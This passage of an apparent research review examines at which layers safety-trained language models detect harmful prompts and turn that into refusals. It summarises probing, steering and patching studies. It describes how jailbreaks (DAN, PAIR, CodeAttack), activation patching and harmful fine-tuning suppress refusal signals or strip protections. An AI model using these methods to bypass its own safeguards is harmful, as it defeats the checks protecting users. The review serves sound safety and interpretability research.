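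Some of Zhou and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In t-SNE plots of Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful and harmless prompts separate clearly only from about layer 8 or 9 (25% to 28% of the depth), long after the classifiers have passed 95%. In the base model, t-SNE separates them poorly at every depth. Zhou and colleagues used the same prompts for both analyses, so much of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from the choice of measure. Pre-training seems to produce a small difference that safety training enlarges, though neither study tested this directly.

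Safety training may also change the direction of the difference. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for a harm direction in small models from four families, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per model. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher along the direction than a random harmless one. In the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Llama-3.2 families, the base model's direction separated the prompts in the safety-trained version almost as well as that version's own direction, with an AUROC at most 0.010 lower. In Gemma-3, safety training rotated the direction by 73 degrees, and the AUROC was 0.057 lower. The base model of every family could separate the prompts, which supports Zhou and colleagues on that point.

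### From an early signal to a refusal

If a base model already separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, safety training must do something else to make it refuse. Zhou and colleagues looked for this change in the middle layers using the logit lens, which translates a layer's internal state into words. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the first few layers gave meaningless words. From about layer 16 to layer 24, or 50% to 75% of the depth, harmless prompts gave agreeable words such as "glad" or "sure", while harmful ones gave words such as "sorry" or "illegal". The last layers then turned these into the standard opening of an answer or a refusal. Base models gave words like "answer" for both kinds of prompt.

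To measure how uniform the middle layers are, the researchers took the five highest-scoring tokens for each harmful prompt and checked how often the same tokens recurred across prompts. For $N$ prompts and $k = 5$, the consistency at layer $l$ is

$$C_l = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in T_l}\frac{f_l(t)}{N},$$

where $f_l(t)$ is the number of prompts with token $t$ among their top five and $T_l$ is the set of the five most frequent tokens. Llama-2-13B-Chat averaged 0.81 over eight middle layers and answered 1% of jailbreak prompts. Vicuna-7B averaged 0.25 and answered 65%. Across seven models, the correlation between consistency and the success of jailbreaks was −0.81. For plain harmful prompts it was weaker, at −0.52. Seven models from a few families are a small sample, and thorough safety training could produce both uniform refusals and resistance to jailbreaks without one causing the other.

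Zhou and colleagues also argue that jailbreaks leave the early signal intact but disrupt its link to refusal. In their tests of three published jailbreak methods, the early-layer classifiers could tell jailbreaks, plain harmful prompts and harmless prompts apart with high accuracy, while the words in the middle layers became mixed or agreeable.

The classifier result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the classifier could have learned to spot the style of jailbreaks without detecting harm. Jailbreaks were a separate class in the training data, and they often have unusual wording or formatting. A better test would be to train the classifier only on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then check whether it classifies jailbreaks as harmful.

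In an intervention on the middle layers, Zhou and colleagues replaced the last token's state at layer 22 of 32 (69% of the depth) with the average state from five harmless prompts. They did this only while the model was producing the first token of its reply. They call this form of activation patching logit grafting. The share of plain harmful prompts that the model answered rose from 11% to 79% for Vicuna-7B and from 0.2% to 24% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only from 0% to 1.7% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

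So a change late in the network can undo a refusal even when every earlier layer has processed the harmful prompt normally. But the replacement removes all the information at that position, including the topic of the question, so it can't isolate the link that Zhou and colleagues propose. It also doesn't show that a jailbreak produces the same state. The small effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat may mean that its last nine layers attend again to the harmful words at earlier positions, or that the model starts to comply and then refuses.

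### Which layers affect refusal

Li and colleagues define safety layers as the layers that matter most for security. To find them in each model, they start the scaling test described earlier with the range between the layer where the angular gap appears and the layer where it first levels off. They adjust the upper end of the range and then the lower end, judging each change by how many of the 721 harmless prompts with alarming verbs the model refuses.

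Scaling layers of Phi-3-mini by a factor of 0.8 weakens them and should make the model refuse less. The unaltered model refused 270 of the harmless prompts. Scaling layers 11 to 13 lowered the count to 209, and extending the range to layer 14 and then layer 15 lowered it to 190 and then 149. Adding layer 16 raised it to 181, so layer 15 became the upper limit. Starting at layer 10 or 12 instead of 11 also gave higher counts, so the final range was 11 to 15. Strengthening the layers by a factor of 1.2 led to the same range, where refusals peaked at 368.

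The factor can be too large or too small. At 1.5, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered "How to kill time?" with repetitive nonsense about smiles. At 1.05, the counts for different ranges were too similar to show any boundary.

Li and colleagues then tested the ranges by fine-tuning. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model weakens its refusals, even when the new data is harmless. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmless examples, and in some runs they froze part of the network so that its weights couldn't change. The table shows the share of 520 harmful questions that each model answered afterward.

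| Model | Safety layers (share of depth) | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Earlier layers frozen | Later layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6–14 of 32 (19–44%) | 1.4% | 10.6% | 2.9% | 33.7% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 of 32 (19–38%) | 5.8% | 44.4% | 9.6% | 59.4% | 37.3% |
| Gemma-2B-it | 6–11 of 18 (33–61%) | 3.3% | 18.3% | 5.6% | 19.4% | 19.8% |
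| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 of 32 (34–47%) | 0.8% | 40.0% | 7.1% | 34.0% | 35.1% |

On average, ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate by 25.5 percentage points, while fine-tuning with the safety layers frozen raised it by only 3.5. The number of frozen layers can't explain the difference. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing the nine safety layers gave a lot of protection, but freezing the 17 layers after them gave none. Freezing the first six layers of either Llama model did more damage than freezing nothing, perhaps because the training then had to change the safety layers more.

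Freezing the safety layers protects the model only partly. When Li and colleagues added 200 harmful examples to the 1,000 harmless ones, Llama-2-7B-Chat still answered 68.3% of the harmful questions with those layers frozen, compared with 93.5% with nothing frozen.

These results are good evidence that the safety layers matter for refusal, but much weaker evidence that the model first recognises harm there. If layer 3 marked a prompt as harmful and layers 6 to 14 only converted the mark into a tendency to refuse, freezing layers 6 to 14 would protect the model just as well. (Li and colleagues also place semantic analysis after the safety layers, on separate evidence.)

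Other interventions point to early layers too, but less consistently. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, strengthened and weakened one layer at a time and counted safe responses to 2,000 harmful queries in each of 18 languages. The sensitivity of layer $l$ is

$$S_l = \left|C_l^{+} - C_l^{-}\right|,$$

where $C_l^{+}$ and $C_l^{-}$ are the numbers of safe responses with the layer strengthened and weakened. Summed over all languages, the most sensitive layer was layer 8 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (25% of the depth) and layer 9 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct (28%). The second result falls inside the range of 6 to 12 that Li and colleagues had found for the same model in 2024. Since the earlier study counted refusals of harmless prompts and the later one counted safe responses to harmful prompts, the agreement is reassuring.

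In Qwen3-8B, however, the most sensitive layer was layer 19 of 36 (53% depth). The ranking also depends on the language. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the next most sensitive layers after layer 8 were layers 2 and 15 (6% and 47%) in English, and layers 18 and 19 (56% and 59%) in Dutch. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the first layer was one of the next two most sensitive layers in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

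The first layer may be sensitive for reasons unrelated to harm. Every later layer depends on it, so altering it could affect how well the model reads language. The measure can also miss important layers. For example, if strengthening and weakening a layer each removed 100 safe responses, the difference would be zero.

Li and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues (2024) pruned layers from Llama-2-Chat to see which removals reduced safety most, and identified entirely different safety layers from those Li's group found. Unlike Li's method, pruning tests which layers a model can't do without, so it may miss a layer that strongly affects refusal if other layers can compensate for its loss. Agreement on "early layers" between studies that use different interventions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems unless the layer numbers also match.

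### Words, topic or intent

A probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts at layer 3 might be detecting dangerous words such as "bomb", a topic such as weapons, or an intention to hurt someone. It might also be detecting a difference between the two sets of prompts that is unrelated to harm.

Zhou and colleagues found this problem in their own data. As a check, they trained the classifiers to tell harmless prompts written by GPT-4 from harmless prompts written by Claude 3 Opus. The topics were very similar and people would find the prompts hard to tell apart, but the classifiers still averaged about 95% accuracy across the layers. One known difference was length, since the GPT-4 prompts averaged 9.8 tokens and the Claude prompts 13.9. In the main experiment, the harmful prompts came from published test sets and the harmless ones from these two models, so the classifiers could have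 reached high accuracy by detecting who wrote a prompt.

Punctuation can be enough to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer points out that harmful prompts in AdvBench all end with a full stop, while instructions in Alpaca, a common source of harmless prompts, typically don't. A classifier that uses only the final character separates the two sets almost perfectly. In a study of the last token, this difference would be available to the model from the first layer on.

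In the most thorough test of the problem, *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained linear classifiers on the last layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using Alpaca for the harmless prompts and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions for the harmful ones. Accuracy was around 99% on held-out prompts from the same sources but fell sharply on new collections of harmful prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the classifier trained with BeaverTailsEval dropped from 99.5% to 41.7% on AdvBench and 29.0% on HarmBench. The one trained with ForbiddenQuestions scored 15.2% on AdvBench and 7.5% on HarmBench.

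Guessing would have scored about 50%, so these classifiers were systematically misclassifying harmful prompts as harmless. The harmful training prompts were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions, so the classifiers were probably relying on style. AdvBench and HarmBench contain harmful instructions, which are closer in style to the harmless training prompts.

Three further experiments in the same study show what the classifiers had picked up:

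- A classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on prompts from the same sources, usually above 95%. Access to a model's hidden states added little.
- GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words in harmful prompts with innocent ones and kept the structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still treated most of these prompts as malicious. On the altered AdvBench prompts, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right only 20.6% of the time. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy rose to 96.0%.
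- On harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

Both sentence patterns and individual words can trigger a probe. The bread example is especially strong evidence against the idea that such a probe measures intent, because a person asking how to bake intends no harm.

The researchers also repeated the test at different depths. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes on the first, middle and last layers scored 97.9%, 99.6% and 99.5% on familiar data, but 23.3%, 31.7% and 41.7% on AdvBench. The first layer also did worst on AdvBench in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-14B, but in those models the middle layer did slightly better than the last. Later layers may therefore contain somewhat more general information, although all the probes did poorly on the new data. The first-layer result matters most for working out where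 harm recognition begins, because someone who tested only on familiar data might have concluded from the 97.9% score that the model recognises harm almost immediately.

Three of the models classified between 96.5% and 100% of prompts correctly in every collection, including AdvBench and HarmBench, when the researchers simply asked them whether a prompt was safe. The information needed to recognise harm must therefore be available somewhere in these models during that task, even if a probe trained on a narrow dataset fails to find it.

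This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the researchers used the original prompts for the direct questions, so the models could also have relied on dangerous words. The altered prompts would have been a fairer test. Second, the direct questions instruct the model to assess whether a prompt is harmful. When the model is only preparing to answer a prompt, it might not make that assessment, or might make it at a different layer.

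### Can a better probe find harm itself?

Llorente-Saguer's results are more encouraging. After removing final punctuation from the prompts, Llorente-Saguer fitted directions on AdvBench and Alpaca and tested them on held-out prompts from both, as well as on HarmBench, JailbreakBench and a set of harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones. Across 12 models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, the best method reached a mean AUROC of 0.982 and detected 80% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A measure of how unlikely each prompt was under the model had an AUROC below 0.78.

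The choice of metric may partly explain why Llorente-Saguer's study found such good generalisation and *False Sense of Security* found almost none. *False Sense of Security* reports accuracy at a fixed cut-off, which falls if a new dataset shifts all the scores in one direction. Llorente-Saguer's study reports AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank, so it can stay high after such a shift. The datasets also differ. Llorente-Saguer's new harmful sets consist largely of instructions, like the AdvBench prompts used for fitting, so a direction that partly responds to phrasing would lose less performance on them. Llorente-Saguer's main analysis also took the maximum value over all the tokens in a prompt, while *False Sense of Security* used only the last token.

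The harm direction found in a model depends heavily on which tokens researchers use. At the same layer, the direction found by taking the maximum over tokens lay about 73 degrees from the one found at the last token, yet both gave an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99 when applied to the other kind of data. When Llorente-Saguer removed the main direction and fitted a new one by the same method, average AUROC in the four safety-trained models dropped to 0.598, close to chance. The signal therefore seems concentrated in one direction if researchers always extract it the same way. A different extraction method gives a different direction, so a model does not have a single harm direction.

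The scoring method can determine whether a harm signal seems to be present in the early layers and through much of a model's depth. In the Qwen2.5 models, directions based on straight-line projection fell below an AUROC of 0.80 somewhere between layers 2 and 20 of 24 (8% to 83% of the depth), while a method based on angles stayed above 0.95 throughout.

### What changes with depth

Instead of asking for the first layer that separates harmful prompts, some researchers have examined how the information changes from layer to layer. Li, Song and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many features, only a few of them active at a time, that researchers can label by looking at the text that activates them. They applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded which features became active on harmful queries from HarmBench. The main kinds of feature changed with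 depth:

- **Layer 3** (9% of the depth) had features for individual words and local meaning, such as spoofing, lying and spying.
- **Layer 7** (22%) had features for concrete situations, such as hoaxes, crimes and making bombs or guns.
- **Layer 11** (34%) had features for intent and deception, such as fraud, illicit requests and hiding evidence.
- **Layer 15** (47%) had features for broad violations of safety policy, such as illegal activity, hate and conspiracy theories.

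If this is right, studies that find an early signal and studies that find a later one may be detecting different things. A probe at layer 3 could pick up the word "spying", while the response at layer 11 reflects what the user wants to do. But the categories overlap. "Lying" appears at layer 3 although it is a form of deception, and hoaxes at layer 7 aren't clearly distinct from conspiracy theories at layer 15. The list also describes features that harmful queries activate, but a history essay about spies might activate them too. Even when a feature is active, it may not affect the reply.

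Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, followed a single measure through the whole network. For each layer $l$, they fitted a direction $v_l$ that best separates harmful from harmless prompts relative to the variation within each group. They then computed

$$p_l = \cos\left(h^{(l)}, v_l\right)$$

for the last token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful prompts had values near zero up to about layer 8 (25% of the depth), rose steadily through the middle layers and ended above roughly 0.4. Harmless prompts stayed flat or fluctuated around zero. Three other models of 7 to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

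As with the angular gap, a value near zero in the early layers doesn't mean that those layers contain no information about harm. Mohammad and Bayazıt also trained detectors on different parts of the network. For the Llama model, a detector that used only the first third of the layers had an F1 score of 80.4. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a detector flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, on a scale up to 100.) The score was 84.2 for the middle third, 84.9 for the last third and 86.3 for all layers together. The full detector still scored 77.2 when random directions replaced the fitted ones. Most of each score therefore doesn't require a harm direction, and the first third improves on the random baseline by only about three points.

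The paper also includes a proposition that harmful prompts should have rising trajectories. One of its assumptions is that their projection increases with depth, so the proposition adds little to the measurements.

A more useful finding is that the onset differs between kinds of harm. Mohammad and Bayazıt define onset as the first layer where $p_l$ exceeds a 90th-percentile threshold. Jailbreaks passed this threshold at about layer 7 and social stereotypes at about layer 19, which is 22% and 59% of the depth in a 32-layer model. They attribute the steady rise for jailbreaks to the way such prompts hide their intent and reveal it gradually. That fits poorly with the early onset, since a well-hidden intent should take longer to detect. Alternatively, jailbreaks may have a recognisable style that early layers can detect without identifying the user's intent.

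Stereotypes often contain no dangerous word and depend on what a sentence implies about a group, so a later onset makes sense. The bleach prompt resembles them more than it resembles a question about making a bomb, because its words are ordinary and the danger comes from combining them with the picture. An onset at layer 3 on AdvBench is therefore weak evidence that a model could flag the bleach prompt at a similarly early layer.

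## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

When a model declines to explain how to make a bomb, it has both represented the request as harmful and moved towards a reply such as "I'm sorry". A layer study that reports where "safety" arises could be measuring either process. Wang and colleagues define "safety perception" as the ability to identify and reject harmful inputs, which covers both.

Ordinary test prompts can't separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse, because a safety-trained model refuses nearly all the harmful ones and answers nearly all the harmless ones. A probe for harmfulness could therefore be detecting an upcoming refusal instead. To tell them apart, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

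### Two token positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such prompts to compare two positions in the input. The first, $t_{\text{inst}}$, is the last token of the user's instruction. The second, $t_{\text{post}}$, is the last token of the chat template, directly before the reply, and is the position most last-token studies use. Only a few template tokens separate them, and both positions can draw on the whole request.

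Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 96.0% of harmful instructions from AdvBench with its full template, but only 58.9% when the researchers removed the template tokens after the instruction. The rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The unfamiliar format could explain part of these drops, but they still suggest that much of the decision to refuse forms after the model has processed the user's last word.

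To find out what each position represents, Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states of harmful instructions that the model refused, and did the same for harmless instructions that it accepted. They then scored other prompts by which average they were closer to:

$$s^{(l)} = \cos\left(h^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{refused harmful}}\right) - \cos\left(h^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{accepted harmless}}\right).$$

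At $t_{\text{inst}}$, most harmful instructions that the model answered had positive scores, and most harmless ones that it refused had negative scores. The states there grouped by harmfulness, whether or not the model refused. At $t_{\text{post}}$, the signs reversed in all three models, so the states grouped by whether the model refused. This grouping by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama-2.

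The style of the prompts may have contributed to the result at $t_{\text{inst}}$. Each prompt has its own final token there, and Llorente-Saguer pointed out that final punctuation alone can separate AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts almost perfectly. Zhao and colleagues used prompts from both sets. The refused harmless prompts and some of the accepted harmless ones also came from XSTest, so a shared style could have pulled the refused ones towards the harmless average. But that style should also have had some effect at $t_{\text{post}}$, where these prompts fell on the refused side.

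### Reply inversion

Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction at each position:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu^{t_{\text{inst}}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{t_{\text{inst}}}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}} = \mu^{t_{\text{post}}}_{\text{refused}} - \mu^{t_{\text{post}}}_{\text{accepted}}.$$

In Llama-2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. That alone is weak evidence that they represent different things, because states at different token positions may differ for many reasons.

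Steering with either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9 of 32 (28% of the depth), where it produced refusals 94% of the time. The refusal direction produced them 100% of the time at layer 11 (34% of the depth). These results don't show whether a direction changed the model's assessment of the request or only made the model more likely to produce the wording of a refusal.

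Zhao and colleagues designed the reply inversion task to distinguish these possibilities. They described what the user wanted, asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that assesses the request as harmful should now answer "Certainly", while a general push towards refusal should still produce "No".

| Steering on a harmless request | Ordinary request | Reply inversion |
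|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | "No" |
| Along the harmfulness direction | Tends to refuse | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Along the refusal direction | Refuses | Generally stays at "No" |

Qwen2 behaved as the table describes, although in both Qwen2 and Llama-2 the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals of ordinary requests than the refusal direction did. The researchers also tested harmful requests, for which the correct answer is "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

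This is causal evidence because the prompt and the model stay the same and only the added vector changes. The two tasks together also show that the harmfulness direction does not merely promote the word "Certainly", because adding it makes a model refuse ordinary requests. The refusal direction is harder to interpret, because it could promote negative words in general. The evidence is also limited because the model is explicitly asked to assess harm, which it may not do in the same way when preparing an ordinary answer.

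### From early attention to late MLP blocks

Zhao and colleagues separated recognition from refusal by token position, but the layers where steering worked best were close together. They say they did not study the role of different layers, which several teams examined in 2026.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 (38% of the depth) and diverged in layers 20 to 28 (63% to 88%). A measurement in the middle of this model may therefore mix recognition with refusal. The safety layers that Li and colleagues identified in the related Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layers 6 to 12, end at about the depth where the two directions are most similar.

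Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked at the components within each layer. They compared 18 base models with their safety-trained versions, from three families and with 1 to 27 billion parameters. To measure recognition, they trained separate probes on what the attention heads and the MLP block add at each layer. To measure refusal, they used the logit lens to compare a set of refusal words $\mathcal{R}$ with a set of compliance words $\mathcal{C}$:

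$$\text{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)},$$

where $z_r(h)$ is the score for word $r$. The amount of refusal that a component writes is the change in this score when the model adds the component's output. The researchers then subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, so that a component that promotes refusal for every prompt scores zero.

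Probes detected harm better from attention outputs than from MLP outputs in all 36 models, especially in the early layers. Adding the early attention outputs to the hidden state also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate, while adding the MLP outputs did not. In all 18 safety-trained models, however, the MLP blocks together contributed more to the refusal signal on harmful prompts than attention did.

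Safety training increased this MLP writing in every pair but did not consistently improve the probes' performance. It also moved the writing deeper into the network, with the last quarter's median share of positive MLP writing rising from 23% to 64%. These results support Zhou and colleagues' view that safety training mainly connects an existing distinction to refusal.

Refusal may appear late partly because it was measured with the logit lens, while recognition was measured with probes. But the logit lens showed much less concentration in the last quarter of the base models' layers, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole pattern.

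Weng and colleagues give more direct evidence from an intervention. They copied attention outputs from a harmful run into a matched harmless run, which raised the refusal score. They then repeated the patch while restoring the original MLP outputs in later layers. If the later MLP blocks turn the attention signal into refusal, restoring their outputs should cancel much of the effect. They also patched from a harmless run into a harmful one.

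In Qwen3-8B, researchers patched attention in layers 16 to 19 of 36 (44% to 53% of the depth) and restored MLP outputs in layers 20 to 23 (56% to 64%). On prompts not used to choose the layers, restoring MLP outputs removed 79% of the patch's effect, averaged over both kinds of patch. Restoring attention outputs in the same later layers removed none of it. Restoring MLP outputs removed 83% of the effect in Gemma4-12B but only 27% in Llama-3.1-8B. The interventions also changed the models' replies. In the main experiment, Gemma4-12B refused 14 of 100 harmless requests normally, 58 after the attention patch, and 16 when MLP outputs were also restored.

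These experiments patched attention in the middle of the network, so they don't test the earliest layers, where attention had its largest advantage in the probes. They also don't show that refusal comes from one small set of MLP blocks. In Qwen3-8B, restoring a random set of later MLP blocks removed about 30% of the effect, compared with 65% to 69% for the selected set in the same experiment. In Qwen3.5-9B, restoring the selected set removed only 11% to 19%.

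In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) also found the largest positive effects in the late MLP blocks of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how far a patch moved the next-token probabilities towards those for a harmless prompt, rather than whether the model refused.

Refusal can be produced in late layers even though Li and colleagues' safety layers come earlier. Li and colleagues scale a layer's weights, which changes the input to every later layer, so their method can identify a layer that supplies information about harm. Weng and colleagues' score identifies the component that turns this information into refusal words.

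### Shared recognition across languages

Safety-trained models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer the same request in a language with less training data. They might not recognise the harm in that language, or they might recognise it and still not refuse.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied this in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and Indian languages. In this kind of model, each token passes through only a few of many specialised MLP blocks, called experts. The researchers used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in English and five Indian languages, and computed a separate harmfulness direction for each language.

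At layer 11 (58% of the depth), the English direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the Indian-language directions, which averaged 0.95 with one another. The model therefore represents harm in much the same way in all six languages. The paper gives refusal figures by language only for a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful prompts in Indian languages and 7% in English.

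Kompella and Mahajan also computed a refusal direction for Sarvam-30B by subtracting its average state when it complied from its average state when it refused. This direction was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10. Chua and colleagues found more overlap between the two directions in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, possibly because they computed their refusal direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it includes some of the difference in harm.

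Recognition still influenced refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction at layer 10 in a single pass raised the score of refusal words, but the effect disappeared by the last layer. When the researchers added it for every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced a refusal rate of about 13%. The effect was much weaker from layer 14 (74% of the depth), which suggests that the harm signal has to arrive earlier to affect the decision. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so this gradual process may not occur in models that answer immediately.

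Weaker recognition of harm could contribute to the language gap, so Kompella and Mahajan's conclusion that the gap is not a failure to detect harm is a little too strong. In their data, the harmfulness direction was longer in English than in any Indian language (37.4 compared with 22 to 25), and probes were about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. They also found that the experts whose use was most closely associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages at layer 11, but hardly at all at layer 18, the last layer. This could explain why similar recognition leads to uneven refusal, although the association doesn't prove that those experts cause it.

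### Does a single direction control refusal?

A simpler account explains refusal with a single direction. According to Chua and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed this direction by subtracting the average state on harmless prompts from the average state on harmful ones, using the last template token. Removing the direction stopped models from refusing harmful prompts, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Even if one direction controls refusal, it may not be the model's representation of harm.

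The newer results are consistent with most of this account. Zhao and colleagues took a refusal direction from the same token position, and at its best layer it made Llama-3 refuse every harmless request. Chua and colleagues removed the refusal direction to obtain harmful replies for their analysis. The finding that many MLP blocks write refusal also fits the account, because many components can write along the same direction.

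Reply inversion results cast doubt on the further claim that this direction represents harmfulness. Subtracting the direction can stop a model from refusing a request about bombs, but the model still classifies the request as harmful.

One direction may not be enough to control refusal in every model, though the evidence for this is weaker. In Sarvam-30B, steering along the refusal direction worked in at most one of five trials. That is a very small test, and the model's written reasoning may make it unusual. Chua and colleagues also cite later findings that refusal involves several directions, including ones for role-play and hypothetical framing.

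### Harmful requests that a model recognises but answers

Zhao and colleagues built a detector that roughly estimates how often models answer requests that they recognise as harmful. It averages the harmfulness score at $t_{\text{inst}}$ over all layers and classifies a prompt as harmful if the result is positive. Among harmful instructions that the models had answered, it flagged 93.9% for Llama-2, 59.3% for Llama-3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. By this measure, Llama-2 rarely failed to recognise harm in the harmful instructions it answered. The results for the other two models are much more mixed, which the averages in the clustering analysis tend to hide.

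Fine-tuning separates recognising harm from refusing more clearly. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. The models then answered new harmful instructions, but the harmfulness scores hardly changed.

Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, tested what happens after harm becomes detectable in models that skip layers for some tokens to save computation. One such model, FlexiDepth, is based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and can skip layers in the second half of its 32 layers. It gave harmful responses to 41.67% of the harmful prompts in the WildJailbreak set, compared with 8.33% for the original model. Running all the skipped layers while the model processed the prompt lowered the rate to 9.6%, while running them only during the reply lowered it to 36.4%. Much of the increase in harmful responses therefore came from skipping later layers while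 processing the prompt.

A probe already separated harmful from harmless prompts at layer 16 (50% of the depth), with an AUROC of 0.946. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave a harmful answer even though the probe classified the prompt as harmful at layer 20 (63% of the depth). As with any such probe, some of the probe's accuracy could come from differences in vocabulary.

Li and Harris then switched single later layers on or off during prompt processing. Skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer for six combinations of prompt and layer. In one of them, the model refused to write a fake news report when layer 21 (66% of the depth) ran but wrote it when that layer was skipped, although the probe had strongly flagged the prompt at layer 16. Running a skipped layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change. Skipping a later layer can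 therefore reverse a refusal even after harm is detectable, but this happened in only about 3% of the refusals tested. Other layers may often compensate for a missing one.

Jailbreaks can affect harm recognition, refusal or both. Chua and colleagues compared successful prompts from three published methods at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B (84% of the depth). DAN, which uses a persona, left the harmfulness signal active but suppressed the refusal signal. CodeAttack, which presents requests as code, suppressed both. PAIR, which rewrites requests, suppressed only the harmfulness signal. The PAIR prompts still succeeded, so activity along the refusal direction at one layer doesn't guarantee a refusal.

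During the replies to DAN and PAIR prompts, the hidden states resembled those for ordinary harmful replies. The model could therefore fail to detect harm in the prompt, detect it in its own reply, and still continue. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) found a similar separation over longer conversations, where harmfulness became easier to detect with each stage but remained only weakly aligned with a proxy for refusal.

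### Linking recognition to refusal

If some failures come from a weak link between recognition and refusal, strengthening that link should reduce them. HARC, the training method that Chua and colleagues propose, attempts this. For a harmful prompt, it measures the cosine $p_{\text{harm}}$ between the state at $t_{\text{inst}}$ and the harmfulness direction, and the cosine $p_{\text{ref}}$ between the state at $t_{\text{post}}$ and the refusal direction. The training penalty is

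$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

which disappears only when both cosines reach a target $m$. For harmless prompts, the penalty applies to positive values instead. HARC uses the same penalties on the first 32 tokens of the reply, so that it can also catch harm that the model registers only while answering. Two further terms train the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

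The penalty has two separate parts, so it doesn't directly make refusal depend on recognition. The link forms because training activates both directions on the same prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues applied the penalty mainly to layers 25 to 28 (78% to 88% of the depth), and the two directions became much more similar in those layers and later ones.

The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The average covers four jailbreak methods, including CodeAttack.

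| Model | Training | Average attack success | CodeAttack success | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

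HARC reduced successful attacks without making the models refuse more of the harmless XSTest prompts, and average scores on general ability tests hardly changed. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning doesn't show that coupling caused the whole improvement, because ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that preserves answers to harmless prompts. Someone with access to the weights could easily remove the protection by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

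Defence against CodeAttack improved least in both models. Chua and colleagues explain that coupling can amplify a harm signal but can't create one, and CodeAttack prompts produce almost no signal. With DAN prompts, the original model already had the harm signal but didn't turn it into a refusal, so a lack of understanding isn't needed to explain the failure.

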